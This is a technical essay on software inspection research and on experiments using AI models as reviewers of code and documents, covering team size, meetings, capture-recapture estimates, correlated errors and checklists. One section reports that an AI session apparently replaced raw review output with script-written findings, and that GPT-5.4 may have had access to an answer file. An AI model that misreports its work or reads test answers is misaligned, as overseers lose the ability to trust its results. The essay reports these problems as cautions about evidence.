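Porter's team ruled out two teams of four as too expensive, which left seven arrangements. Each reviewer first searched the code alone, without a checklist or special role, and then the reviewers met while one of them paraphrased it. Of the issues recorded at these meetings, 60 percent concerned style or readability and 22 percent led to no change. The team counted only the remaining 18 percent, which were true defects.

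| Teams | Reviewers per team | Repair between sessions | Inspections | Median working days until the meeting | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 7 | about 10 | fewer than one team of two or four |
| 1 | 2 | – | 26 | about 10 | no different from one team of four |
| 1 | 4 | – | 13 | about 10 | no different from one team of two |
| 2 | 1 | no | 18 | about 10 | no different from one team of two |
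| 2 | 1 | yes | 5 | about 10 | no different from the same teams without repair |
| 2 | 2 | no | 15 | about 10 | no different from one team of four |
| 2 | 2 | yes | 4 | 20 | no different from the same teams without repair, over the same months |

"No different" here means that any difference could have been due to chance. The median over all 88 inspections was 12 defects per 1,000 lines, and the researchers plotted the densities for each arrangement but did not list the values. A second reviewer helped, but going from two to four did not measurably improve the result, and neither did splitting four people into two pairs. Person-hours rose with the total number of reviewers, so four people took more time than two for about the same result.

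Making repairs between inspections by two pairs of reviewers doubled the wait to 20 days. In *What Makes Inspections Work?*, Porter and Votta attribute the delay to scheduling the second inspection. AI reviewers don't have other commitments to schedule around, so using them would remove most of this delay.

### How much the result can bear

Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so Porter's team compared the number found per 1,000 lines. This comparison is fair only if every piece of code starts with about the same density of defects. The density evidently varied, because the median number found per 1,000 lines fell from 18 in the first three months to 10 afterwards.

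The drop matters because the researchers stopped using three arrangements early in 1995. They abandoned the single-reviewer arrangement because it found too little, and both arrangements with repairs because authors felt they were doing the work twice. Over the whole project, two pairs with repairs seemed to find more than two pairs without, but all four inspections with repairs took place early, when there was more to find.

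Interim results from small samples can be misleading. After 34 inspections, Porter, Toman and colleagues reported under the same title that two pairs found over a third more defects than one team of four. Only four of those inspections had used a team of four, and the advantage was gone by the 88th inspection.

The final comparison could still have missed a modest benefit. Simulations had suggested that five inspections of each kind would be enough to detect a difference of 7.5 percentage points in recall. But the simulated code had an average of 53 to 107 defects per 1,000 lines, while the real teams found about 12. At that rate, a team finds about four defects in a 300-line piece, so one lucky find changes the count by a quarter. The experiment would probably have shown a difference if four reviewers found twice as many defects as two, but it could easily have missed a gain of a quarter.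 All the data also come from one project in one company.

### Who reads the code

Results varied widely even among inspections with the same arrangement. Porter, Siy and colleagues looked for the reasons in a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (1997). About half of the variation in the number of defects found was associated with the size of the code, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether two particular reviewers took part. Judging by the figures in their analysis, those two reviewers accounted for roughly 18 percent of the variation, while team size, number of sessions and repairs together accounted for about 2 percent. None of the arrangements looked better after allowing for the people and the code.

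The percentages for code size and part of the compiler are weak evidence of how well anyone searched, because both factors affect how many defects there are to find. The researchers chose the two reviewers from the pool of 11 because those two fitted the data best, which probably exaggerates the reviewers' influence. The researchers couldn't separate the author's effect from that of the code, because each developer wrote particular parts. One person wrote 17 of the 19 pieces of the symbol table, where reviewers found the fewest defects, and either the author or the task could be the reason. Authors did clearly affect how long an inspection took, perhaps because they scheduled the meetings.

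One of the two influential reviewers, called Reviewer F in the paper, found almost as many true defects as style issues, which was unusual among the compiler's developers. Reviewer F never did an inspection alone, so the poor results of single-reviewer inspections may partly reflect who did them.

Porter and Votta concluded that better ways of reading, such as giving each reviewer a different task, would improve inspections more than reorganizing the teams. If the same is true of models, replacing a weak reviewer with a better one would help more than adding another stage.

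### What meetings add and what they lose

Many developers shared IBM's belief that meeting as a group helps reviewers find more defects. Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) report in *A Review of Software Inspections* that in a survey at AT&T, which then owned the Lucent laboratories, 79 percent named this "synergy" as a reason inspections work. But when Votta checked design inspections at the company, only about 5 percent of the defects had first been found in the meeting. Watts Humphrey, a writer on software management, put the share at 25 percent, and in the Lucent experiment it was 30 percent. Porter's team suggests that Votta's reviewers may have prepared more thoroughly because mistakes in a design do more damage. Design teams were also larger, so more people had already searched before the meeting.

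Even 30 percent doesn't show that meetings are worth holding, because the reviewers might have found the same defects in another hour of reading alone. Porter and Votta describe an experiment that tested this with 21 graduate students and 27 professional developers. Some teams read a document to get to know it and then met to find defects. Others searched alone and then met. In the remaining teams, everyone searched alone twice and never met. Those teams found the most defects, but they also raised the most false alarms, according to *A Family of Empirical Studies* (2010), a set of lecture slides on this research. Of 42 defects, only one was significantly more likely to be found when teams met.

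Meetings can also lose defects when a reviewer notices one while preparing but the team decides it isn't a problem or never discusses it. In an earlier experiment with students, these losses cancelled out the gains. At Lucent, the teams dropped 26 percent of the issues that reviewers brought to the meeting. Much of this was useful filtering, since only 13 percent of the issues from preparation were true defects, but nobody knows how many of the dropped issues were true defects.

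Defects lost in meetings may help explain why four-person teams at Lucent did not find twice as many defects as pairs. About twice as many would be expected, because each reviewer in a team of four found about as many defects while preparing as each reviewer in a pair, and reviewers seldom found the same ones. Porter's team notes that the larger teams dropped more issues in their meetings, possibly including real defects. Chance could also be responsible, since a typical piece of code had about four defects.

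### Nine teams and one document

Some researchers used many more than two sessions. In an *N-fold inspection*, several teams inspect the same document independently, and a moderator combines their lists. Porter, Siy and Votta describe a test in which nine teams of three students searched a requirements document with 99 planted defects. The average team found 35 percent of the defects, and all nine together found 78 percent. The inspection took 324 person-hours.

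The inventors of the method took this as support for their claim that parallel teams don't duplicate each other's work, noting that no defect was found by all nine teams. But nine teams that each find 35 percent of 99 defects make about 312 finds in total. Those finds covered only about 77 different defects, so each one was found about four times on average.

The teams also missed many of the same defects. If every defect had been equally easy to find and the teams' misses had been independent, all nine would have missed only 2 percent of the defects (0.65⁹). The actual figure was 22 percent. Some defects were evidently much harder to find than others, and repeating the same kind of search was a poor way to find them.

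### Estimating how many errors remain

After an inspection, a team wants to know how many errors are left. *Capture-recapture* estimates this from the overlap between the errors that different reviewers found. *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models* explains that the method comes from biology, where researchers use it to estimate the size of animal populations. For example, they catch some fish, mark them and let them go. If 60 percent of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about 60 percent of the fish in the lake.

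Suppose one reviewer finds *n*₁ errors, another finds *n*₂, and *m* errors are on both lists. The share of the second reviewer's errors that the first one also found, *m*/*n*₂, is an estimate of the first reviewer's recall. That recall is also *n*₁ divided by the unknown total *N*. Setting the two equal gives:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 have not been found.

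The formula assumes that one reviewer's finding an error doesn't change the other's chance of finding it. Shared blind spots break this assumption. Suppose the document really has 30 errors, and 10 of them follow from a false belief that both reviewers hold, so both miss them. They search the other 20 independently and again find 12 and 10, with 6 in common. The formula still gives a total of 20 errors with 4 hidden, when 14 are actually hidden. No one could detect this from the two lists, and using two AI models that learned the same falsehood in training would lead to the same kind of underestimate.

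The estimate is also too low when some errors are easier for both reviewers to find, even if both can find every error. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on a set of bugs, half of which people had caught. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, or 71.9 percent overall. For every 100 bugs, people caught 50 and the AI reviewer caught 71.9, including 39.8 that people had also caught. Together they caught about 82, which left 18 hidden. The formula would estimate a total of 50 × 71.9 ÷ 39.8, or about 90 bugs, with only 8 hidden.

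In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also note that the method tends to underestimate the number of faults that remain. They propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on experience.

Porter's team at Lucent rejected capture-recapture for a different reason. Their inspectors often found completely different defects, so *m* was zero and the formula divided by zero. Two people who each find one or two defects in a short piece of code will often have none in common by chance, so this doesn't show that the reviewers had different strengths. *Context Engineering* (2026), a practitioner's account of working with AI models, describes a more lopsided case. The AI tool that built a document caught almost none of its false citations and arithmetic errors, while a separate auditing tool caught nearly all of them.

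A common correction adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives an estimate even when the reviewers find no defects in common, but that estimate is not very reliable. If two reviewers find two defects each and share none, the estimate is 3 × 3 ÷ 1 − 1 = 8, and a single shared defect would lower it to 3.5.

Using more reviewers makes the estimate steadier. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four, twice as many as the Lucent results suggest an inspection needs. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues found in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations recommended a version that allows some defects to be easier to find than others. That version handles these differences better, but it still cannot count a defect that every reviewer is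 bound to miss.

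## A second model as reviewer

A new session of the same model retains any errors it learned in training, which a model from another developer might not share. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared these two options by having several models review the same work.

### Ten ways to review the same work

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten short Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each piece, such as wrong facts, contradictions and missing parts, for a total of 150. Song distinguishes four ways in which a reviewer can be independent:

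- *Context.* The reviewer has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- *Time.* The reviewer reads the work once, with no memory of an earlier review.
- *Role.* The reviewer does not work under the author's direction and so has less cause to defer.
- *Model.* The reviewer is a different model from the author.

Opus reviewed the work in four of the ten conditions, and models from OpenAI and Google reviewed it in the other six. Some reviewers also saw the request Opus had received. Each condition covered all 30 pieces three times, for a total of 900 sessions.

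| Reviewer | What the reviewer saw | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, original session | whole conversation | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| Opus 4.6, second pass in the same session | conversation and first review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Opus 4.6, new session as a sub-agent | request and work | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Opus 4.6, new session | work only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
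| GPT-5.4 | request and work | 38.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | work only | 39.8 | 27.5 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | request and work | 24.9 | 30.6 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | work only | 29.3 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | request and work | 20.0 | 35.1 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | work only | 23.9 | 34.2 | 27.0 |

*Precision* is the share of a reviewer's findings that matched a planted error, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. A program matched findings to planted errors by line number and shared keywords. It could credit a finding that pointed to the right line for the wrong reason, and it counted reports of real defects that nobody had planted as false alarms.

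A new session of Opus scored 1.5 points higher than the original session, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). The two also differed in whether they saw the request. The result fits Farrag's finding that access to the conversation made little difference to how many visible defects a reviewer found.

GPT-5.4 found the most errors, but its F1 lead over the new Opus session could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, found fewer errors than the new Opus session, so coming from a different developer was not enough to make it a better reviewer.

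The outside models did best on the tutorials, where all six of their conditions scored higher than all four with Opus (30 to 42 against 17 to 25). On code, Opus in a new session scored highest. Song used only ten pieces of each kind and did not test these differences, so they are at most a hint about which reviewer suits which work.

Outside reviewers also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own training. By a rough keyword count, these gaps accounted for 187 of their 1,995 false alarms. In 136 of the 187, the reviewer objected that some feature or tool did not exist, apparently because the reviewer had never encountered it.

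### A corrected result and incomplete records

The Opus reviews come from an earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026). Its first version reported that a new session was significantly better than self-review, but it tested only the first of three runs and wrongly stated that the ranking held in all three. The new session scored higher in the first run (37.2 to 25.7) and the third (23.7 to 19.4), but self-review scored higher in the second (28.6 to 25.0).

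Song corrected the paper after finding that the records of the 360 Opus reviews were incomplete. The records contain none of the model's raw output, because the AI session that ran the reviews copied the findings into files. In several runs, all 30 files have the same timestamp. In the third self-review run, 92 percent of the descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files, so nobody can confirm that they are a reviewer's unedited findings.

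Song left out this run, which had the lowest self-review score. Including it would have made the new session's advantage significant (p = 0.043 instead of 0.26). The other Opus records remain unverified, which weakens every comparison that involves them.

The records for the outside models do include raw output, but Song has no record of which working directory the tool running GPT-5.4 used. The tool can read files in that directory, so GPT-5.4 may have had access to the answer file. None of its findings mentions the file, but this does not rule out access.

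### A second pass

When Opus reviewed its work again in the same conversation, its F1 fell to 21.7, the only score significantly below that of a new session. Opus was prompted to focus on parts it had not mentioned before, which may explain some of the drop in recall. But precision also fell, from 26 to 21 percent.

*More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) moved the second round of review into new sessions. In one version, a separate session playing the author answered the first reviewer's questions, and another reviewer then read the work along with the questions and answers. Recall rose from 53 to 61 percent, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per piece. The second round produced about nine new false alarms for every new error it found. In a pilot, some reviewers began to criticize the answers instead of the work.

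A second reviewer that saw only the work did no better, with a recall of 62 percent and 9.7 false alarms per piece. Song concludes that one round is best, but F1 weights a missed error and a false alarm equally. A team reviewing pacemaker software might gladly check nine false alarms to find one more error.

The single review in this study had an F1 of 37.6, compared with 28.6 for the same kind of review in the earlier paper. Song attributes the difference to an improved matching program that handles Korean word endings better. But the reviewers also reported 9.3 findings per piece instead of 4.5, which the matching program does not affect. The F1 scores are therefore useful for comparing conditions within one study, but not across studies.

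### How much a second reviewer adds

If two reviewers work separately and someone merges their lists, the share of errors they cover depends on how many each finds and how much the lists overlap. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be their recalls and *b* the share of all errors that both find. Adding the recalls counts the shared errors twice, so the coverage *c* is:

*c* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *b*

The overlap *J*, or Jaccard index, is the share found by both divided by the share found by at least one, so *J* = *b*/*c* and *b* = *Jc*. Putting this into the first equation gives *c* = *r*₁ + *r*₂ − *Jc*, and therefore:

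*c* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) ÷ (1 + *J*)

Suppose two reviewers each find 40 percent of the errors. If their misses are independent, they both find the same 16 percent (0.4 × 0.4), and together they cover 64 percent. Their overlap is then 16/64, or 0.25. Song measured average overlaps of about 0.41 between Opus and the outside models and 0.52 between two new sessions of Opus. The two reviewers would cover 57 percent with an overlap of 0.41 and 53 percent with an overlap of 0.52.

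In this example, replacing the second session with a different model of equal ability gains four points. Keeping the overlap at 0.52 but raising the second reviewer's recall from 40 to 50 percent gains more than six.

In the experiment, one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7 percent), while two reviews by Opus found 64 (42.7 percent). The gain of 14 percentage points is significant, with a plausible range from 7 to 22. Each review took place in a new session where the model had only the work to read.

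However, GPT-5.4 was also the stronger reviewer. Its single review found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together. Opus found 56 errors in its first run, which Song used for the mixed pair, and 37 and 29 in the other two. The Opus pair that found 64 must therefore combine the first run with one of the others, which implies an overlap of 0.45 (with the 37) or 0.33 (with the 29). The mixed pair's overlap was 0.41, only slightly below the first figure and above the second. If the second Opus review had found 37 errors with an overlap of 0.41, the pair would have found 66 errors instead of 64. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from adding a reviewer that found more errors.

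On the 29 pieces for which every session worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. Song therefore says the experiment does not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more capable one.

The mixed pair's misses were also far from independent. If they had been independent, Opus and GPT-5.4 together would have caught about 96 errors instead of 85. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 87. These totals don't account for false alarms, and the mixed pair would probably raise more of them than two Opus reviews would, because GPT-5.4 has lower precision.

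Song also looked for the effect in ReaLMistake, an older collection of answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2, many of them wrong. A mixed pair of reviewers detected only 0.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers than two reviews by the model that wrote them (plausible range −1.2 to 2.2). This gives no sign that mixing models helps with naturally occurring errors. However, it is a weak test of the newer result, because the reviewers were models from early 2024 and only had to say whether an answer contained an error.

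### Difference or ability

A broader study does suggest that it matters how different the reviewer is from the model it reviews. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had 37 open models judge whether answers were right on nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku to graduate-level science. The models belong to families, such as Llama 3 or Qwen3, whose members differ mainly in size.

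Lu's team measures the benefit as *verifier gain*, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. This gain estimates how much accuracy would rise if the first model kept trying until the verifier accepted an answer. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82 percent of the accepted answers are right and the gain is 22 points. If it instead accepts 60 percent of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

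Verification helped most when the verifier came from a different model family and least when a model judged its own answers. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Verification also helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions, where a verifier needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered.

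Training Qwen models to reason made them more useful as judges of other families' answers but less useful as judges of their own, which widened an existing gap. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in 1 to 2 percent of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's.

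Part of the advantage of reviewing work from another model family may still come from a difference in ability. Weaker models in other families fail on problems that a strong verifier can solve, and the verifier should catch those errors more easily than its own.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, found some evidence that a different model can help detect errors even if it is no more capable than the first. They gave one model's answer to a second model and measured how improbable the answer's words were under the second model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, this measure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73 percent of the time on average. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

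Gorbett and Jana found no relation on MMLU between how well this worked and how much more accurate the second model was. But they tested only 15 pairs of models on MMLU, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters. On open trivia questions, a stronger second model did help.

### Claude and Codex as each other's reviewers

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (run in OpenAI's coding agent Codex). Each model wrote programs for 116 contest problems, then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run code, and had to submit a final program.

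| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | – | – | 91.4 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8 |
| Codex | none | – | – | 71.6 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7 |

Self-review raised Codex's pass rate by 13 points but did not improve Claude's. Codex had more errors left to find, and Xiang and colleagues suspect that Claude had already checked its work while writing. Claude took 86 seconds per problem, compared with 38 for Codex.

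Claude reviewed Codex's programs somewhat better than Codex did, but the difference was only six programs. Codex made Claude's programs worse overall, repairing 30 percent of the failing ones but breaking 12 percent of the working ones. By the break-even formula, its review would help only a writer with a pass rate below about 71 percent. No combination did better than Claude writing alone, so a developer with access to Claude would have done at least as well to have it write the program without a reviewer.

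Xiang's team read some of the cases and noticed that helpful reviews tended to repair one detail, while harmful ones replaced a working solution. In one problem, Codex discarded Claude's working method for tracking a median and wrote a different one that failed. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it required a final program every time and didn't include a step for deciding whether the draft needed any change. Not every repair involved finding an error in the reasoning. In one case, Claude fixed Codex's program just by removing formatting marks that had kept the testing software from reading it.

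### Models that make the same mistakes

A second model cannot help with an error that it would make too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models that answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time. It would have happened a third of the time if each model had picked one of the three wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

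Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the most extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information links the two.

Models could agree on wrong answers without any common training, since exam questions often have one especially tempting wrong option. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models look wrong together. But a reviewer should catch tempting mistakes, and when two models make the same one, their agreement is falsely reassuring. When Kim's team graded models against another model's answers, the grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct.

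*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. It also reports that model judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. If the trend continues, a second model will add less to a review as models improve, even if each one becomes a better reviewer.

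These studies mostly measure how models answer questions, so they do not directly show how often two reviewers miss the same error in a text. A link is plausible, though, because in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, models that repeated a mistake when they answered a question again also tended to approve that mistake.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared mistakes by keeping programmers apart. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each fail once in a thousand cases and their failures are independent, both will fail only once in a million.

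*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After passing 200 tests, the programs ran on a million more.

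Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by calculating the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, the angle is 0 degrees when that point is at the end and 180 degrees when it is in the middle. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Keeping the programmers apart did not prevent this, because each made the mistake independently. Programs from the two universities shared faults, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group had several in common with other participants.

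Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of describing it inaccurately.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI agents in place of the students. Combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. Of these, 27 never failed in a million tests. The other 21 had 429 joint failures, where chance would predict 115. Of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different coding tools, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

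The most common mistake was again in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them.

Voting still reduced failures. Ron's team tried every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be 173. About a third of the groups still failed on some inputs because at least two of their three programs were wrong together. A majority of three AI reviewers could likewise be wrong about the flat triangle.

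## Checklists and assigned reading tasks

A reviewer told to try long, flat triangles might catch the mistake with the circles even if they would have made it themselves. Inspection researchers therefore also studied what instructions to give each reviewer.

### Ways to direct a reader

*The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) describes three common methods of inspecting requirements. In *ad hoc reading*, readers get no method and rely on their own experience. In *checklist-based reading*, they work through a list of things to check. In *perspective-based reading*, each reader takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document, such as a tester or a designer. A *scenario* also gives each reader a separate task, which is to follow a procedure for finding one class of fault.

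Suppose a document for a boiler contains the requirement "When the water level falls below the minimum, the system shall sound an alarm."

- An unguided reader may notice that the requirement gives no figure for the minimum, or may notice nothing, since the sentence sounds sensible.
- If a shared checklist includes the question "Does every response have a time limit?", all the readers should notice that this one has none.
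- One reader's scenario might be to list every action the system starts and find the requirement that ends it. This reader discovers that nothing ever stops the alarm. A colleague with a different scenario compares the units used for the water level throughout the document.
- A reader who takes the tester's viewpoint tries to write a test and doesn't know what should happen when the level is exactly at the minimum. A reader who takes the operator's viewpoint wants to know how to silence the alarm.

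### Scenarios against checklists

Porter, Votta and Basili compared unguided reading, checklists and scenarios in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (1995). Their 48 graduate students worked in teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements documents, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator and one for a car's cruise control. The members searched alone for up to two hours and then met to combine their findings. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first document and 26 in the second, none of them planted.

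Unguided readers received only a short classification of faults, such as missing functions and inconsistent information. Checklist readers received detailed questions from industrial checklists, grouped under the same headings. Each reader on a scenario team had a procedure for one class of fault, either inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

Porter and Votta's *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* reports a repeat of the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent. The table shows the average share of the known faults that a team found.

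| Readers | Document | Unguided (%) | Checklist (%) | Scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Water level | 43 | 41 | 57 |
| Students | Cruise control | 31 | 24 | 45 |
| Professionals | Water level | 24 | 17 | 43 |
| Professionals | Cruise control | 27 | 15 | 33 |

Scenario teams did best in every row. The checklist did not help the students, and the professionals did worse with it than without it. None of the professionals' four checklist inspections found a larger share of the faults than their weakest unguided inspection. But each figure for the professionals averages only two inspections.

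The professionals found fewer faults than the students, perhaps because most of each document was in a formal notation that industry rarely used. The students were taking a course in formal methods.

The "unguided" readers knew which classes of fault to look for, so the experiment shows only that detailed questions added nothing to a short list of fault types. The list itself may still have helped. Porter and Votta also accept that the scenario teams may simply have been more able. Any team that used scenarios in its first inspection had to use them again in the second, because the researchers feared that the procedures would influence how its members read afterwards.

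Scenarios gave readers a procedure and also divided the work among them. *A Family of Empirical Studies* has some evidence that the procedure itself helped. On the water-level document, individual scenario readers found more of the faults their procedure targeted than other readers did, and just as many of the rest, so a narrow task did not seem to make them overlook other faults. Finding those other faults matters a good deal to the result, because Porter and Votta estimated that the three scenarios together covered only about half of the faults the checklist covered.

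Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio in Italy (1997) and Sandahl and colleagues in Sweden (1998) independently repeated the experiment, and neither group found scenarios better. In the Swedish experiment, with 24 undergraduates, the choice of document explained the differences in detection better than the reading method did. The advantage of scenarios is therefore uncertain and may depend on how well the procedures suit the readers and the faults.

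### Perspectives and object-oriented code

Basili and colleagues tested perspective-based reading in 1996 with professional developers at NASA. Farrag, reviewing this work, writes that teams found more of the defects when they combined readers with different perspectives. The benefit was clearer on general-purpose documents than on NASA's own, perhaps because the developers already had good ways of reading familiar documents.

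A later replication by Regnell and colleagues (2000) found no significant difference between the perspectives, according to Moreira (2026) in *IACDM*. If testers and users find much the same faults, a team gains little from having both. Perspective-based reading could still help, because someone who has to write a test from a requirement must read it more closely than someone who only has to approve it. In that case, all the readers could use the same perspective.

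Code raises another problem when the parts of a defect are far apart. In an object-oriented program, one piece of code may inherit its behaviour from a second and call on a third, so a reader can't judge it from the page in front of them. Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, identified this as one of the main difficulties in inspecting such programs. He developed and compared three ways to read them:

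- With a checklist, the reader looks for known types of defect.
- With the systematic method, the reader writes a short specification of what each piece of code does, which means looking up whatever it depends on.
- With the use-case method, the reader follows a task, such as booking a flight, through all the code that carries it out.

Dunsmore recommends that a team combine at least two of these methods. A checklist suits recurring defects, but finding other defects requires understanding the code more deeply or following the program from one part to another.

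### What a checklist adds and leaves out

A checklist helps when a reader would recognize an error but doesn't think to look for it. This is why Fagan's lists drew on past defects, as did the personal lists of the engineers Vallespir and Nichols studied. A list can also supply knowledge the reader lacks, such as a rule of the programming language.

A checklist question doesn't include instructions for answering it. Porter and Votta give the example "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" A reader can glance at the document, see several definitions and answer yes. To answer properly, they would have to list the interfaces and look up each one, which a scenario requires them to do.

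This makes missing material especially hard to find, because a reader can't come across it on the page as they might a wrong number. Asking "Is anything missing?" only helps a reader who already has some idea of what should be there. In the boiler example, the reader gets that idea from the scenario, because each action on their list needs a requirement that ends it.

A checklist may also draw attention away from errors that are not on it. Readers with limited time spend some of it on the questions, and they may feel finished once they have answered them all. This explanation fits the table, where the checklist teams scored below the unguided teams in all four rows, but the differences among the students were small enough to be due to chance.

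### Lists of defects in a model's prompt

Researchers often add a checklist to the prompt when they ask a model for a review, but they seldom test whether it helps. Song, for example, gave every reviewer that saw only the work the same four questions, which covered factual accuracy, internal consistency, problems in real use, and anything a reader could misunderstand. Since all these reviewers had the questions, nobody can tell what difference they made.

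Farrag tested this in his experiment on design documents. His request to the single reader listed the kinds of defect to look for. After the main experiment, he removed that list and had the same model review all 47 documents three more times without the drafting conversation. The share of visible defects it found fell from 88.4 to 84.4 percent, or 17 fewer out of 423 chances to find one. The share of omitted decisions it found hardly changed, at 62.4 percent with the list and 62.9 percent without it.

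The reviews without the list were done about a week later with a newer release of the software that ran the model, so even the four-point drop may have had another cause. The list made little difference, and it named broad kinds of defect that a capable model would probably look for anyway. One of these was omissions, but knowing that a decision may be missing does not help a reader work out which one.

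A more specific list had a much larger effect in another experiment. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had models check backtests, which measure how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. A backtest can look far too good if, for instance, the program uses tomorrow's price to decide what to buy today. The researchers planted eight types of flaw and paired every flawed backtest with a sound one that was otherwise the same, so they could count false alarms as well as flaws found.

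DeepSeek's V4 Flash reviewed 48 flawed and 48 sound backtests as code, and the same number described in prose. It did this with three different prompts.

| Prompt | Flaws found in code (%) | False alarms on sound code (%) | Flaws found in prose (%) | False alarms on sound prose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 72.9 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 37.5 |
| List of the eight flaws | 100 | 20.8 | 100 | 2.1 |
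| List, plus a warning that sound backtests are common | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a firm has this model check the code of 100 strategies, of which 10 are flawed. At these rates, the model would find about 7 of the flaws without a list and wrongly object to 84 sound strategies. With the list, it would find all 10 and raise 19 false alarms, and adding the warning would eliminate the false alarms.

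The list helped most with flaws that are easy to overlook. Even without it, the model found every case where the code used future prices. But it found only one of six cases where the program had prepared its data using the whole period, including the part meant for testing the strategy. With the list, it found all six.

Without the list, the model may have missed some flaws because it failed to name them correctly. It objected to 45 of the 48 sound programs but got credit for only 35 of the 48 flawed ones, so it probably objected to many of the other 13 too, but for the wrong reason.

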